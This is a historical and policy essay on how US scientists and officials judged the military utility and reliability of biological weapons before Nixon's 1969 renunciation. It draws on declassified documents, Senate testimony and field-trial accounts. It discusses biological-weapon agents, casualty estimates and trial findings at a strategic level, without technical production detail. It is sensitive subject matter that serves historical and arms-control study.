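# Expert assessments of biological weapons' military utility and the 1969 US renunciation

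## What biological weapons were and what the United States held in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced US biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same in return. The United States had worked on such weapons since the Second World War. Scientists advising the government had argued that they were unreliable, that they added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that the American programme mainly helped weaker states develop biological weapons of their own. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, opened for signature in 1972. Judging the scientists' advice requires knowing what these weapons were, what the United States held, and what its government planned to do with them.

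### Germs, toxins and chemicals

A biological weapon is a living organism, such as a bacterium or virus, that an attacker uses to cause disease in people, animals or crops, together with the means of delivering it. A chemical weapon works by poisoning and contains nothing alive. Toxins are harder to classify because they are poisons that living organisms make, or the same substances made chemically, and they cannot multiply or spread from person to person. The US Army (2009), in a history compiled in 1977 and released decades later, counted toxins from living organisms as biological and distinguished them from synthetic poisons. Not everyone in government classified them that way, and Nixon had to make a separate decision about toxins in 1970.

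The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group compared biological and chemical weapons in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret report that reached the White House two weeks before Nixon's announcement. Biological agents cause illness only after an incubation period, so the group thought them generally useless to a commander who wants quick results. A small amount can infect people over hundreds of square miles, but the attacker will struggle to confine the effects to the target, and some diseases spread beyond the people first infected. Most chemical agents act quickly and so suit a battlefield better, though an attacker needs far more of them.

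National Security Council staff noted in October 1969 that troops can protect themselves more easily against germs than against chemicals, which require cumbersome clothing as well as a mask. But this protection only helps troops who know they are under attack, and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that the United States had no system for detecting a biological attack and no prospect of one.

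Nixon wrote the distinction into official language. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded his decision, he dropped the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and told officials to refer to two separate programmes.

Another distinction is between lethal agents, which are meant to kill, and incapacitating agents, which are meant to make people ill temporarily. This distinction depends on intended and average effects. The National Security Council staff estimated that chemical incapacitants would kill under 2 per cent of victims, which would still mean many deaths if the number of victims were large. State Department lawyers saw no objective way to tell lethal chemical weapons from supposedly non-lethal ones, and the interagency group warned that an enemy in wartime might not see the difference either. Tear gas and herbicides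 are also chemicals, but American officials put them in separate categories, which later caused a good deal of trouble.

### The programme and the arsenal

The programme began as a precaution. In the autumn of 1941 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the National Academy of Sciences to study biological warfare. In February 1942 an Academy committee concluded that it was feasible and urged the government to make the country less vulnerable. According to the US Army history, Stimson passed this on to President Franklin Roosevelt, calling biological warfare "dirty business" but saying that the country had to prepare. A civilian agency started the work, and the Army soon took over most of it. The Army's part employed about 3,900 people at its wartime peak. The public learned of the programme only in January 1946.

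*The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, a chapter by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji in a military medical textbook, dates the first peacetime production of weapons to the early 1950s, when the Korean War and fear of the Soviet Union gave the programme a new justification. The first weapon was for use against crops, and agents for use against people followed within a few years.

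By the 1960s the Army's Chemical Corps ran the programme from three main sites: a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air testing ground at Dugway in Utah and a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). Dugway also tested chemical weapons.

The stockpile held lethal, incapacitating and anti-crop agents. The interagency group counted two biological incapacitants. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of declassified documents, thinks these were probably the bacterium that causes brucellosis and a toxin, so one of the two may not have been a living organism.

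The US biological arsenal was small for a superpower. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, the armed forces kept no large, ready inventory of agents for use against people. They had eight aircraft devices for delivering these agents, no missiles armed with them, and small quantities set aside for special operations. The chemical stockpile, by contrast, held roughly 30,000 tons of agent.

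Biological agents also decay, so the Army had to replace its stocks every year. The National Security Council staff gave the example of wheat rust, a fungal disease of crops, of which the Army replaced 16 tons a year at a cost of $800,000. The Defense Department stopped all replacement in August 1969 while it awaited the outcome of Nixon's review, so the stockpile was already shrinking when he made his decision.

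The interagency group put the cost of the whole biological programme at $36.4 million a year, far less than the $172 million proposed for chemical warfare in the 1970 fiscal year. Research, development and testing accounted for $29.4 million of the biological total, and refreshing the stocks for only $1.5 million. Nixon would therefore save very little by ending the programme, and its defenders could argue that it was cheap to keep.

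### Deterrence, retaliation and some exceptions

The weapons' official purpose was deterrence. Franz and colleagues write that the early programme aimed to discourage others from using biological agents against the United States, and to retaliate only if that failed. Planners called this response "retaliation in kind", meaning retaliation with the same class of weapon the attacker had used.

In 1969, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group looked for a document that set out national policy on chemical and biological weapons in full and found none. The only public statement by a President was Roosevelt's in 1943, which dealt with "poisonous or noxious gases", a phrase that no American official had ever defined. A secret 1959 directive under President Eisenhower went much further, saying that the United States would be ready to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they made its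 forces more effective, if the President so decided. The government rescinded that directive in January 1963 and did not replace it with anything comparable.

The closest thing to a current doctrine was a November 1966 letter from the Secretary of Defense to the Secretary of State. The Secretary of Defense wrote that the President did not "now expect" to authorise lethal chemical or biological weapons against people before another nation had used them, but might authorise incapacitating weapons in "certain situations of national urgency". Three years later, the National Security Council staff took much the same view, that the United States had clearly renounced the first use of lethal germs, but that its policy on incapacitants and anti-crop agents was "uncertain and undefined", with the option of first use still open.

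So the government described its programme as a deterrent but reserved the right to use part of it first. The deterrent was also weak, because eight delivery devices and a perishable stock gave the United States little means of retaliating in kind against the Soviet Union. The National Security Council staff acknowledged this when they advised that keeping a full capability would mean expanding the existing programmes. The choice in 1969 was largely between building a larger force and giving up the small one the country had.

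### The Geneva Protocol

The main international rule on these weapons was the Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 and in force from 1928. It repeats an older condemnation of poison gas in war and extends the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". Zanders explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it belongs to the laws of war and so restricts only the use of these weapons, not their research, production or stockpiling. The Protocol binds its parties only towards one another, and a party attacked with these weapons may use them in response.

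By November 1969 the Geneva Protocol had 84 parties, and 39 states had attached reservations or declarations when they ratified it. Under most of these, the ban would not apply towards any state that broke it first or had never joined. For those countries the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use the weapons first.

The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but never ratified it. Japan was the only other major state that had not joined. Twenty countries had joined since 1965, and Japan was showing interest, so the United States was becoming more isolated.

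The two departments that mattered most, State and Defense, disagreed about whether the rule bound the United States even though it was not a party to the Protocol, and the interagency report prints both legal opinions. The State Department held that so many countries had accepted the basic rule for so long that it had become customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Defense Department answered that the reservations had turned the Protocol into a complicated set of separate agreements between states, and that states had refrained from using the weapons out of policy and fear of retaliation, not because they felt legally bound. It also read "bacteriological" narrowly, which left viruses and fungi outside the ban. This reading had some merit, since the British government had just proposed a new treaty partly because it found the word too narrow.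 But American diplomats had told the United Nations in December 1968 that the word covered all biological agents, so the Defense Department was in effect arguing against its own government.

Biological weapons did not stand in the way of ratification. All the agencies agreed that the United States should not be the first to use lethal germs or lethal gas, that it should reserve the right to retaliate if it joined, and that joining would leave its stockpiles untouched. The National Security Council staff concluded that a policy of no first use would have settled the matter if not for tear gas, which American troops were using in Vietnam.

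### The controversies of 1968 and 1969

Sheep deaths brought all this to public attention. On 13 March 1968 the Army carried out three open-air trials with nerve agent at Dugway, one using a fighter aircraft. From the next day sheep began to collapse in nearby Skull Valley. About 6,400 died within a week and owners slaughtered another 600 that could no longer move or eat, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024). The Modern War Institute (2018), a research centre at the West Point military academy, is more cautious about the early reports. It says that many of the sheep witnesses took for dead were sick and motionless, and that no people or other animals fell ill.

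Dugway officials denied for a week that they had tested any chemical weapons at the time, until Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document on 21 March that confirmed the trial (*That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep*, 2026). A formal investigation then found probable traces of nerve agent in samples from the area, but the Army still did not admit fault.

In May 1969 the Army put off a plan to move 27,000 tons of poison gas across the country and dump it in the sea, pending a review by the National Academy of Sciences. In June the Academy's panel advised the Army to destroy the gas where it was stored if it could, and the Defense Department agreed. On 18 July the *Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers reported that a nerve gas leak had injured 24 American personnel at an American base on Okinawa, the Japanese island then under United States administration.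 Until then nobody had confirmed that the gas was there. Within a week of the protests that followed, the government promised to remove it.

Vietnam was by far the largest case. American forces had used tear gas there since 1965, and the interagency group reported that they had used 1,600 tons in the previous 18 months. American forces also sprayed herbicides to strip cover from roadsides and canals and to destroy crops. The government had first justified tear gas as a humane way to handle mixed crowds of civilians and fighters, but troops came to use it to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and into gunfire. The proposed 1970 budget included $57 million for riot-control agents and their weapons, more than for the entire biological programme.

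All of these involved chemical agents. No germ weapon had leaked or killed any livestock, and a State Department spokesman said in August 1969 that the United States stored none in any foreign country. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed influences on foreign opinion, and the closest to a biological grievance was the Communist campaign of the early 1950s that accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea. But the press, Congress and the government itself were used to discussing "CBW" as one subject, so anger about nerve gas extended to the germ programme. Nixon ordered a review of both on 28 May 1969, seven weeks before the news from Okinawa.

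### Destructive power and military utility

The public debate was about how dreadful the weapons were, but Nixon ordered the agencies to examine, among other things, the "utility" of chemical and biological agents and the circumstances in which the United States might use them.

Destructive power is the harm a weapon can do. Military utility is what the weapon adds to a state's ability to reach its military aims, given the other weapons it has. A weapon can have great destructive power and almost no military utility, which is roughly how the National Security Council staff judged lethal biological agents. They accepted that a small amount could cause infection across hundreds of square miles, but still found "no clearly defined military utility". Their reasons were problems of control, delayed effects and the nuclear weapons the United States already had.

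A commander may have a weapon that works but no good occasion to use it, so two statements in the military's own writing that seem to conflict can both be true. Franz and colleagues state that by the 1960s American scientists had shown biological weapons to be feasible and potentially effective on the battlefield, a conclusion based on years of field trials. The US Army history gives the lack of assured control as the main reason these weapons were rejected "as militarily useful weapons".

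A biological weapon's utility also depends on the opponent. The National Security Council staff saw no significant advantage in incapacitating germs, except possibly in a first strike against an unprepared and unsophisticated enemy that could not escalate. Such germs would have been close to worthless against the Soviet Union.

Not everyone accepted the low rating. According to a footnote in the interagency report, test results so far indicated that forces could control biological agents in anything short of a strategic attack. Mauroni argues that chemical and biological weapons gave both superpowers a step between conventional and nuclear war, and that people who dismiss the weapons have lost sight of this. His argument seems stronger for chemical weapons, which act fast enough to affect a battle, than for biological ones. A harder argument to dismiss, which the Interdepartmental Political-Military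 Group listed in favour of keeping a lethal capability, is that this capability offered a hedge, "at very little additional cost", against technological surprise, meaning an enemy's development of a new agent against which the country has no defence. Someone could agree that the weapons had almost no use in 1969 and still want to keep them for that reason.

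## Why advisers called germ weapons unreliable, and what field trials showed

Much of the scientific case against biological weapons rested on the claim that nobody could predict what an attack would do. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency since 1963, made this argument at a closed hearing on 30 April 1969. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations published the transcript as *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). When the chairman asked what would happen if a missile carried anthrax instead of a nuclear warhead, Meselson answered that nobody knew, and that it could be highly lethal over thousands of square miles or "might kill nobody".

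By then the armed forces had been testing biological weapons for two decades, so Meselson may have been wrong, unaware of the results, or talking about something the tests had not settled.

### The argument step by step

Meselson began by telling the senators that the body's response to a microbe is far less certain than its response to heat, blast and radiation. Resistance to infection varies greatly from person to person, for reasons that biologists in 1969 poorly understood. The microbe also varies because it is alive, and it may be infectious or harmless when it reaches its victim.

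A germ attack also depends on the weather. So does a gas attack, but Meselson thought the effects of chemical weapons were easier to predict. A germ has to survive in the air until someone breathes it in, and its survival depends on conditions that are hard to forecast. Meselson thought the effects of weapons against crops were hard to predict too, since strains of a plant differ in their resistance to disease.

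Living agents also decay in storage, and they act slowly. Meselson put the delay between an attack and the first symptoms at one to a few days. These two defects differ from the others, because a weapon that always took three days to work could still be dependable. But delay makes unpredictability worse for a commander, who may not learn whether an attack has succeeded until it is too late to try something else.

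The remaining worry was that the disease might spread beyond the people attacked. Meselson said military planners considered only diseases they believed could not pass from person to person, but added that "we are not absolutely sure" about this. An agent that infects both people and animals might also establish itself in local wildlife and keep causing disease after the war.

On 30 October 1969, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked how anyone could rule out an epidemic crossing from Western Europe into the East, according to the National Security Council minutes *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the population could be prepared. This is a weak answer, since preparing a population for a disease would be hard to hide from the enemy.

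### How separate uncertainties combine

Several moderate uncertainties can combine into a very large one, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a planner's best estimate is that an attack will cause 10,000 casualties. The estimate depends on human resistance, the weather and the survival of the agent, each of which could raise or lower the result by a factor of three. The attack would cause about 370 casualties (10,000 divided by 27) if all three turned out badly for the attacker, and 270,000 if all three turned out well.

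These are the extremes, and independent factors seldom all err in the same direction. Suppose that each factor is equally likely to cut the result to a third, leave it unchanged or triple it. There are then 27 equally likely combinations:

| Casualties | Combinations out of 27 |
|---|---|
| about 370 | 1 |
| about 1,100 | 3 |
| about 3,300 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 7 |
| 30,000 | 6 |
| 90,000 | 3 |
| 270,000 | 1 |

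In 19 of the 27 cases the result is within a factor of three of the estimate, so the planner has some idea of what to expect. But an attacker who needs at least 10,000 casualties will fall short in 10 cases, more than a third of the total. The average is about 30,000, three times the best estimate, because a few very large outcomes raise it. This uncertainty makes the weapon a poor choice for the attacker, but also more frightening to the people it is aimed at.

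In this example, if trials established how the agent behaved in a given kind of weather and how well it survived, only human resistance would remain uncertain, and the range would shrink to between about 3,300 and 30,000. Whether biological weapons were still unreliable in 1969 therefore depends on which of these uncertainties the American trials had removed.

### The science advisers' panel

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), the panel of outside scientists that advised the White House, completed its own study in the summer of 1969. Ivan Bennett, a physician who directed New York University's medical centre, chaired its group on biological and chemical warfare. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, summarises the recommendations from a memorandum that Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science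 adviser, sent to Kissinger on 22 October. The scientists wanted the United States to renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy existing stocks and keep none in future. DuBridge agreed, and wanted any such decision widely publicised to overcome the "skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" that he thought earlier policy had created.

The panel still wanted to keep production plants on standby and continue work on toxins. Standby plants would have made little sense if its members had been certain that biological weapons would always be useless. At the October meeting, Ronald Spiers of the State Department estimated that moving from research to production would take two to three years from scratch, and a plant in reserve would shorten that. Some of the objections to germs, such as the risk of an epidemic, do not apply to toxins. The panel seems to have judged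 living agents as they stood in 1969 and kept these options in case it was wrong.

After Nixon's announcement, Bennett was still asking whether the threat from a deliberate release differed enough from natural disease to need its own defensive research programme, and whether all such research could be done openly. He put these questions to Meselson in a letter of 11 March 1970, written for the President's Science Advisory Committee (1970). Meselson answered in a July 1970 paper that secret work on new agents would itself be dangerous, because an extremely harmful disease could escape by accident. So he was worried about uncontrolled spread from future research as well as from stored weapons.

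A group outside government had reached a similar view on 25 July 1969, when 29 biologists, chemists, physicists, lawyers and arms control specialists met at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Meselson and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the meeting. Slater (1969), president of the Salk Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, reported the group's view in a letter to Kissinger. The need for a biological capability, the group judged, was "probably minimized by the uncertainties" of developing, delivering, detecting and protecting against the agents.

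The letter's reasoning mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Doubt about whether a weapon can be developed and delivered is a reason not to rely on it. But a weapon that is hard for the victim to detect or protect against is more attractive to an attacker, and a country facing such a weapon might want a deterrent.

The agreement among the scientists is also weaker evidence than it first appears, though they may well have been right. The same people took part in several of the efforts, so the assessments were not independent. Meselson chaired the July meeting, and Slater enclosed his Senate testimony with the letter. Bennett chaired the PSAC panel and served on the United Nations group that reported that summer.

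### What the trials were for and what they found

The large trials were meant to settle doubts like Meselson's. In June 1950 the Committee on Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Warfare (1950), which advised the Secretary of Defense and was led by the industrial researcher Earl Stevenson, concluded that biological agents could probably be effective in war. But nobody knew how effective, because no country had used them on a large scale or tested them adequately. The committee described biological warfare as "of unproven military worth" and recommended field tests large enough to establish its value for both attack and defence.

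Some of the tests that followed used simulants, supposedly harmless substances that stand in for a real agent. Wampler quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who lists tests in the New York subway, at Washington's National Airport, in California and Texas, and over the Florida Keys. Such tests can show how exposed a population is, but not how many people would fall ill from a real agent, because a simulant is not supposed to make anyone ill.

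The Pacific trials of the 1960s used real agents. Ed Regis described them in *The Biology of Doom* (1999), drawing on documents the government had recently declassified. In *Biological warfare*, a review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker writes that in 1964 the United States ran a series of 20 tests over the open ocean, exposing caged monkeys on five boats stationed up to 100 miles away. According to Tucker, the largest test demonstrated that biological attacks on the populations of entire cities were feasible. He adds that extensive field trials had found the agents' behaviour "fairly predictable" under a wide range of conditions.

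This is strong evidence against part of the reliability argument. If Tucker's account is right, the armed forces had greatly reduced the uncertainty about weather and survival in the air, at least for the agents they tested. Regis argues that dependence on the weather cannot by itself make a weapon useless, because armies used poison gas extensively in the First World War and gas depends on the weather too. The comparison is imperfect, since germs have to stay alive and gas does not, but it shows that commanders will accept a good deal of uncertainty.

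Human resistance was much harder to test. Monkeys are only a stand-in for people, and nobody could ethically expose people to a lethal agent. The Army tested non-lethal agents on volunteers, including Seventh-day Adventist soldiers whom Guillemin describes as vaccinated. Results from vaccinated soldiers are a poor guide to the effects on an unprotected city population that includes children, old people and the chronically ill. An ocean is also a much simpler test setting than a city.

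Meselson accepted in his testimony that testing could improve reliability. When a senator asked whether Switzerland or Israel could make a biological weapon, he doubted that either could make a reliable one unless it committed itself to "a large research and testing effort". The United States had made such an effort, so the disagreement was over how far it had improved the reliability of the American weapons. Meselson told the senators that the human response would remain uncertain, and the Pacific trials did not refute that.

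Some people in the Defense Department thought the question was settled in the weapons' favour. A Pentagon options paper written during Nixon's review called biological weapons reliable and controllable. The interagency report's footnote on control was more qualified, making an exception for a strategic attack. At the October meeting, Vannoy said the Joint Chiefs had proposed changes to the report to give "a better balance to the pros and cons".

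### Whether the programme ended at its height

Regis argues that Nixon stopped the programme at the height of its success. According to Tucker, Nixon's public reasons were "demonstrably false". Nixon had said that biological weapons were unpredictable, potentially uncontrollable and might cause global epidemics. Tucker answers that the agents had proved fairly predictable in the trials, and that none in the American stockpile spread from person to person.

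Tucker is more convincing about epidemics, at least for the weapons the United States held. Meselson's caution that nobody could be completely sure about person-to-person spread is fair, but such spread could fall far short of a global epidemic. Tucker overstates how predictable the weapons were. The trials showed how agents behaved in the air and how they affected monkeys, but left considerable doubt about their effect on people.

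The claim about the programme's height is true of what American scientists knew about making these weapons work, but not of its forces or budget. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that funding for research, development and testing peaked at $39 million in fiscal year 1964, and that the Defense Department had since cut it to about $30 million. Tucker writes that the Army had filled "large volumes" of agent into munitions by the late 1960s. But Vannoy told the October meeting that the United States had no militarily significant quantities of lethal biological agents. His statement deserves more weight because he was arguing for keeping the weapons and had every reason to make the arsenal sound useful.

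Regis himself calls biological weapons "exceedingly poor" weapons, although he accepts that they kill efficiently. In his view, a weapon wins wars by showing immediate, visible force that persuades the enemy to give in, and a silent disease that appears days later cannot do this. Tucker is unconvinced, suggesting that a hidden threat may be more demoralising than a visible one. He mentions Gulf War veterans who found a possible Iraqi biological attack among the most stressful parts of the war. Their stress shows that the fear is real, but it did not stop them from fighting. Regis's view is notable mainly because he reached it while believing that the trials had succeeded, so the case against the weapons does not depend entirely on their being unpredictable.

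### What the international experts said about civilians

The international reports of the period examined what biological weapons could do to whole populations. U Thant, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, appointed 14 experts, who met three times between January and June 1969. They came from both sides of the Cold War and included Bennett, the British government's chief scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman, and a chemist from Moscow State University. The United Nations published their unanimous report as *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969).

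The experts concluded that if countries used chemical or biological weapons on a large scale, "no one could predict how enduring the effects would be" or how they would affect society and the environment, and that the attacker would be in as much danger as the victim. They also said that the weapons could cause an enormous loss of life, so the group, which included government scientists from several countries, saw no conflict between unpredictability and mass casualties. However, they used "unpredictable" more broadly than Meselson did. He meant mainly that an attacker could not forecast the number of victims, while they were also thinking about lasting damage to health, society and nature.

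The World Health Organization contributed to that study, and its own consultants published a fuller report, *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, in 1970, after Nixon's announcement. Their best-known estimate was that an anthrax attack on a city of 500,000 people could kill 95,000 and incapacitate another 125,000. The estimate assumed a successful attack, so it is not evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

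These judgements differed greatly from official American opinion in 1950. Stevenson's committee listed the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" among the misconceptions about biological, chemical and radiological weapons. U Thant used the phrase in his foreword to the 1969 report, but also wrote that nuclear weapons were several orders of magnitude more destructive.

### How a weapon can be unreliable and still cause mass casualties

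In an October 1969 summary, National Security Council staff called biological agents "relatively unreliable" because their effects were "difficult to predict". They warned in the same summary that a secret attack could kill a large part of the American population. They used "unreliable" to mean that the possible outcomes varied widely, and these could include very bad ones.

The two claims also matter for different decisions. A commander planning an operation needs to know the least that a weapon will achieve, because other plans depend on it, while a government protecting its people has to worry about the most that the weapon might do. In the invented example above, the attacker has more than a one in three chance of falling short of the target of 10,000 casualties, while the defender faces a 4 in 27 chance of at least 90,000. Both could reasonably take the weapon seriously and still refuse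 to depend on it.

The purpose of the attack also matters. An attacker who wants to disable a particular headquarters by a particular morning needs precision and speed, but one who wants to kill many civilians, and does not much care how many or when, can tolerate delay and widely varying results. Vannoy told the October meeting that biological weapons would be highly effective against a civilian population. Vincent McRae, of the White House Office of Science and Technology, said that the armed forces would rarely choose them because their effects are delayed and the human response is uncertain. Both could be right, as Kissinger seemed to recognize when he suggested that these weapons would mainly be used against cities over a period of time.

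So unreliability was a good reason for the United States not to depend on biological weapons in battle, but it did not make anyone safe from them. An unreliable weapon could also still deter an enemy, who might hesitate to risk an attack that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, even if it might kill nobody. The advisers had to point to the country's nuclear weapons to show that it did not need biological weapons as a deterrent.

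### Who knew the trial results

The outside scientists had uneven access to the evidence. Meselson told the senators that he had read classified material and visited Fort Detrick in the summer of 1963, the year before the Pacific tests that Tucker describes. He continued to advise the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and may have seen later results. He deliberately kept classified material out of his prepared statement, and the published transcript has many deletions, so his public remark that nobody knew what an anthrax warhead would do is weak evidence of how much he had been told. The general public knew far less, and the Pacific tests were part of a wider programme that Mauroni lists among the government "scandals" over these weapons.

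Officials had better access, but they did not all draw on the same evidence. At the October meeting McRae said that "we have little data" for judging how effective biological weapons would be, even in an attack on an island, and he thought the degree of incapacity they would cause was ambiguous. At the same meeting Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency, which ran the government's publicity abroad, mentioned American experiments in which the weapons had been extremely effective inside certain buildings. The minutes do not record anyone reconciling these statements or mentioning the Pacific trials, although Vannoy was defending the weapons and had the most to gain from citing the trials.

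McRae may not have known about the Pacific results, but perhaps it is more likely that he knew of them and thought they left the important question open, since he was talking about how people would respond and the trials had used monkeys. In the same discussion he said that an effective chemical incapacitant would be more useful than a biological one because it would act quickly and people would respond to it predictably. Someone could reasonably hold that position while accepting that biological agents could travel a long way and still infect. But the officials who advised Nixon to give up the weapons do not seem to have tested their view against the best opposing evidence, at least in the meeting where they discussed the arguments.

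## Why a nuclear power was said to gain little from them

By 1969 the United States had nuclear weapons that could destroy Soviet cities, and the advisers thought these could already do anything lethal germs could. A country with nothing better for the same job might have kept germ weapons despite their unreliability. In *CB weapons*, Meselson described the military role of lethal germs as killing populations over large areas, which the nuclear powers' strategic forces could already do. His main point was that a nuclear power had no need of them, though he also thought they would be "vastly inferior" to nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

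On this view, the value of a weapon is what it adds to the weapons a country already has. Suppose, with invented figures, that nuclear weapons alone would deter 95 out of 100 possible attacks, and germ weapons alone would deter 60. If the two worked independently, germ weapons would deter 3 of the other 5 attacks, but the real gain is probably close to zero, because disease will seldom frighten an enemy willing to risk nuclear destruction. A country without nuclear weapons would gain the full 60, which is roughly why Meselson thought germ weapons held some advantages for poor countries.

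The argument's weak point is its assumption that the enemy will always believe the nuclear threat. A president who would launch missiles in response to an anthrax attack on New York might not do so if a biological attack sickened a garrison or ruined a harvest. The better objections in 1969 concerned cases like these.

### First use, deterrence and retaliation

In their October 1969 summary, the National Security Council staff classed lethal germs as "generally strategic, purely anti-population weapons". This left few situations in which the United States might use them first. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, these weapons would probably be redundant, since nuclear weapons would already be hitting the same population. The staff put anti-crop weapons in the same category, as a way of starving a population in an unlimited war.

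According to the National Security Council minutes of the 30 October meeting, Spiers could imagine using germs first, "almost as a strategic weapon", but thought the United States would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why it would need germs as well. Vannoy replied that this depended on how much destruction the country wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example, which is odd because many of the people killed would be allies. He presumably meant that germs would leave buildings and industry standing.

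The staff thought the value of lethal germs for deterrence was "highly doubtful at best", since any enemy who feared American retaliation would already fear its nuclear weapons. Kissinger's briefing notes, in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, used almost the same words to describe their value for both deterrence and retaliation.

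Retaliation would also be slow. The victim would have to notice the attack, deliver a counterattack, and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. According to the minutes that Mauroni reprints, DuBridge told the full National Security Council on 18 November that incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two, so about a month could pass before the enemy suffered anything. Meselson estimated a much shorter incubation period, which would reduce the delay, but the government would still have to recognise an outbreak as an attack and work out who was responsible. The staff added that an enemy expecting retaliation would have time to prepare its defences.

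Delay is a stronger objection to using germ weapons in retaliation than to using them as a deterrent. Germs that take a month to work cannot stop an advancing army, but the certainty of an epidemic a month later might still dissuade a government from attacking. DuBridge's point about delay therefore does not by itself show that germ weapons could not deter. The argument also depends on the nuclear arsenal, which could threaten greater harm sooner.

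The case for incapacitating germs as a deterrent or for retaliation was even weaker. The staff found that they had "no basic deterrent function" and no apparent value for retaliation. Meselson explained that non-lethal weapons deter very little in a world "oversupplied with lethal weapons", and concluded that only a country planning to use them first could justify having them. The staff saw a possible advantage only in first use against a weak enemy, and they thought the political damage would be high even then.

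### Meselson's Senate hearing

Meselson had made the case six months earlier, at his closed Senate hearing. The chairman, Senator J. William Fulbright, said he had called it "to inform an ignorant person", meaning himself. Meselson appeared as a private citizen. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations released the transcript on 23 June, and Meselson's edited version, *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, reached a wider audience in January 1970.

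Congress was then arguing over a proposed defence against ballistic missiles. The Secretary of Defense had warned that the Soviet Union might be building a force that could destroy American missiles in a first strike. Fulbright wondered whether the Russians would find it simpler to explode anthrax over New York or the eastern seaboard.

Meselson argued that a Soviet biological attack on the United States would be even more foolhardy than a nuclear one. A first strike makes military sense only if it reduces the victim's ability to retaliate, and disease does not damage missiles in their silos. Days would pass before people began to die, and "in those days we could fire all the missiles we have" at the Soviet Union. Even after that, the survivors could launch missiles. He called germs "ridiculous" as strategic weapons and said it would be "absolutely lunatic" to use them against a nuclear power.

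Senator Stuart Symington asked how anyone would know who had launched a germ attack, since a submarine could fire a missile from far out at sea. Meselson admitted he did not know. But he thought the attacker had a worse problem, because the United States might find out who was responsible, or simply assume it, and would still have its whole nuclear force. This is a good answer while there is one obvious suspect but, as Symington pointed out, it gets weaker as more countries acquire the weapons. The National Security Council staff took secret attack seriously for this reason. But American germ weapons would not have helped, since a country that cannot identify its attacker cannot retaliate with germs either.

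Symington then suggested something smaller, such as "a tap at Berlin" or an attack on crops. Meselson agreed that germ attacks became realistic at a smaller scale, and limited his claim to major strategic threats among nuclear powers.

Fulbright and Senator Clifford Case also asked whether germs would add to the deterrent as a second-strike weapon if the Russians had destroyed every land-based American missile. Meselson's point about missiles does little to answer this, because a retaliating country wants to punish the attacker and may no longer care whether it can disarm him. Meselson argued instead that nuclear weapons were a far better deterrent because their effects were predictable. He could have added that the germs would also need a means of delivery that had survived the attack. Fulbright himself noted that the Secretary's warning left out the Polaris missile submarines. As long as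 those survived, the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Biological weapons might also weigh less, since a much smaller amount might cover the same area. Meselson thought this mattered little because nuclear warheads were already compact and most of the weight was in the missile that carried them.

He also had an objection that did not depend on how well the weapons worked. He said a country that advertised germs as strategic weapons would be announcing a war on populations, and would lose any chance of an understanding to limit the damage once a war had started. This objection is less convincing than his others, because both sides' nuclear forces already threatened cities.

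### The Joint Chiefs' case

In the review, only the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability. Vannoy argued for this on 30 October, and the Chiefs' chairman, General Earle Wheeler, put the case to Nixon on 18 November.

The best argument for keeping biological weapons was that a nuclear response to a biological attack might be too large. In the minutes Mauroni reprints, Wheeler said that without biological weapons the United States would have to answer such an attack with a massive conventional or nuclear response, and that a nuclear one risked escalation. Biological weapons would give the President an option short of nuclear war. But lethal ones would mainly harm civilians, and a government whose cities had been attacked this way might escalate anyway. The staff thought that retaliation in kind would probably achieve no military objective.

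Vannoy added that if the two sides later agreed to strict limits on nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological weapons force with nothing to match it. The minutes record no reply. He was right that nuclear weapons make biological ones redundant only while the country keeps its nuclear weapons. But the limits would have to be very strict, since even a much smaller nuclear force could destroy the main Soviet cities.

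The Joint Chiefs also pointed out that the programme was cheap. Wheeler put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year. But that money bought very little, since Wheeler himself measured the stockpile "in terms of pounds, not tons". The other agencies also weighed non-financial drawbacks, including foreign opinion and the loss of freedom to support arms control.

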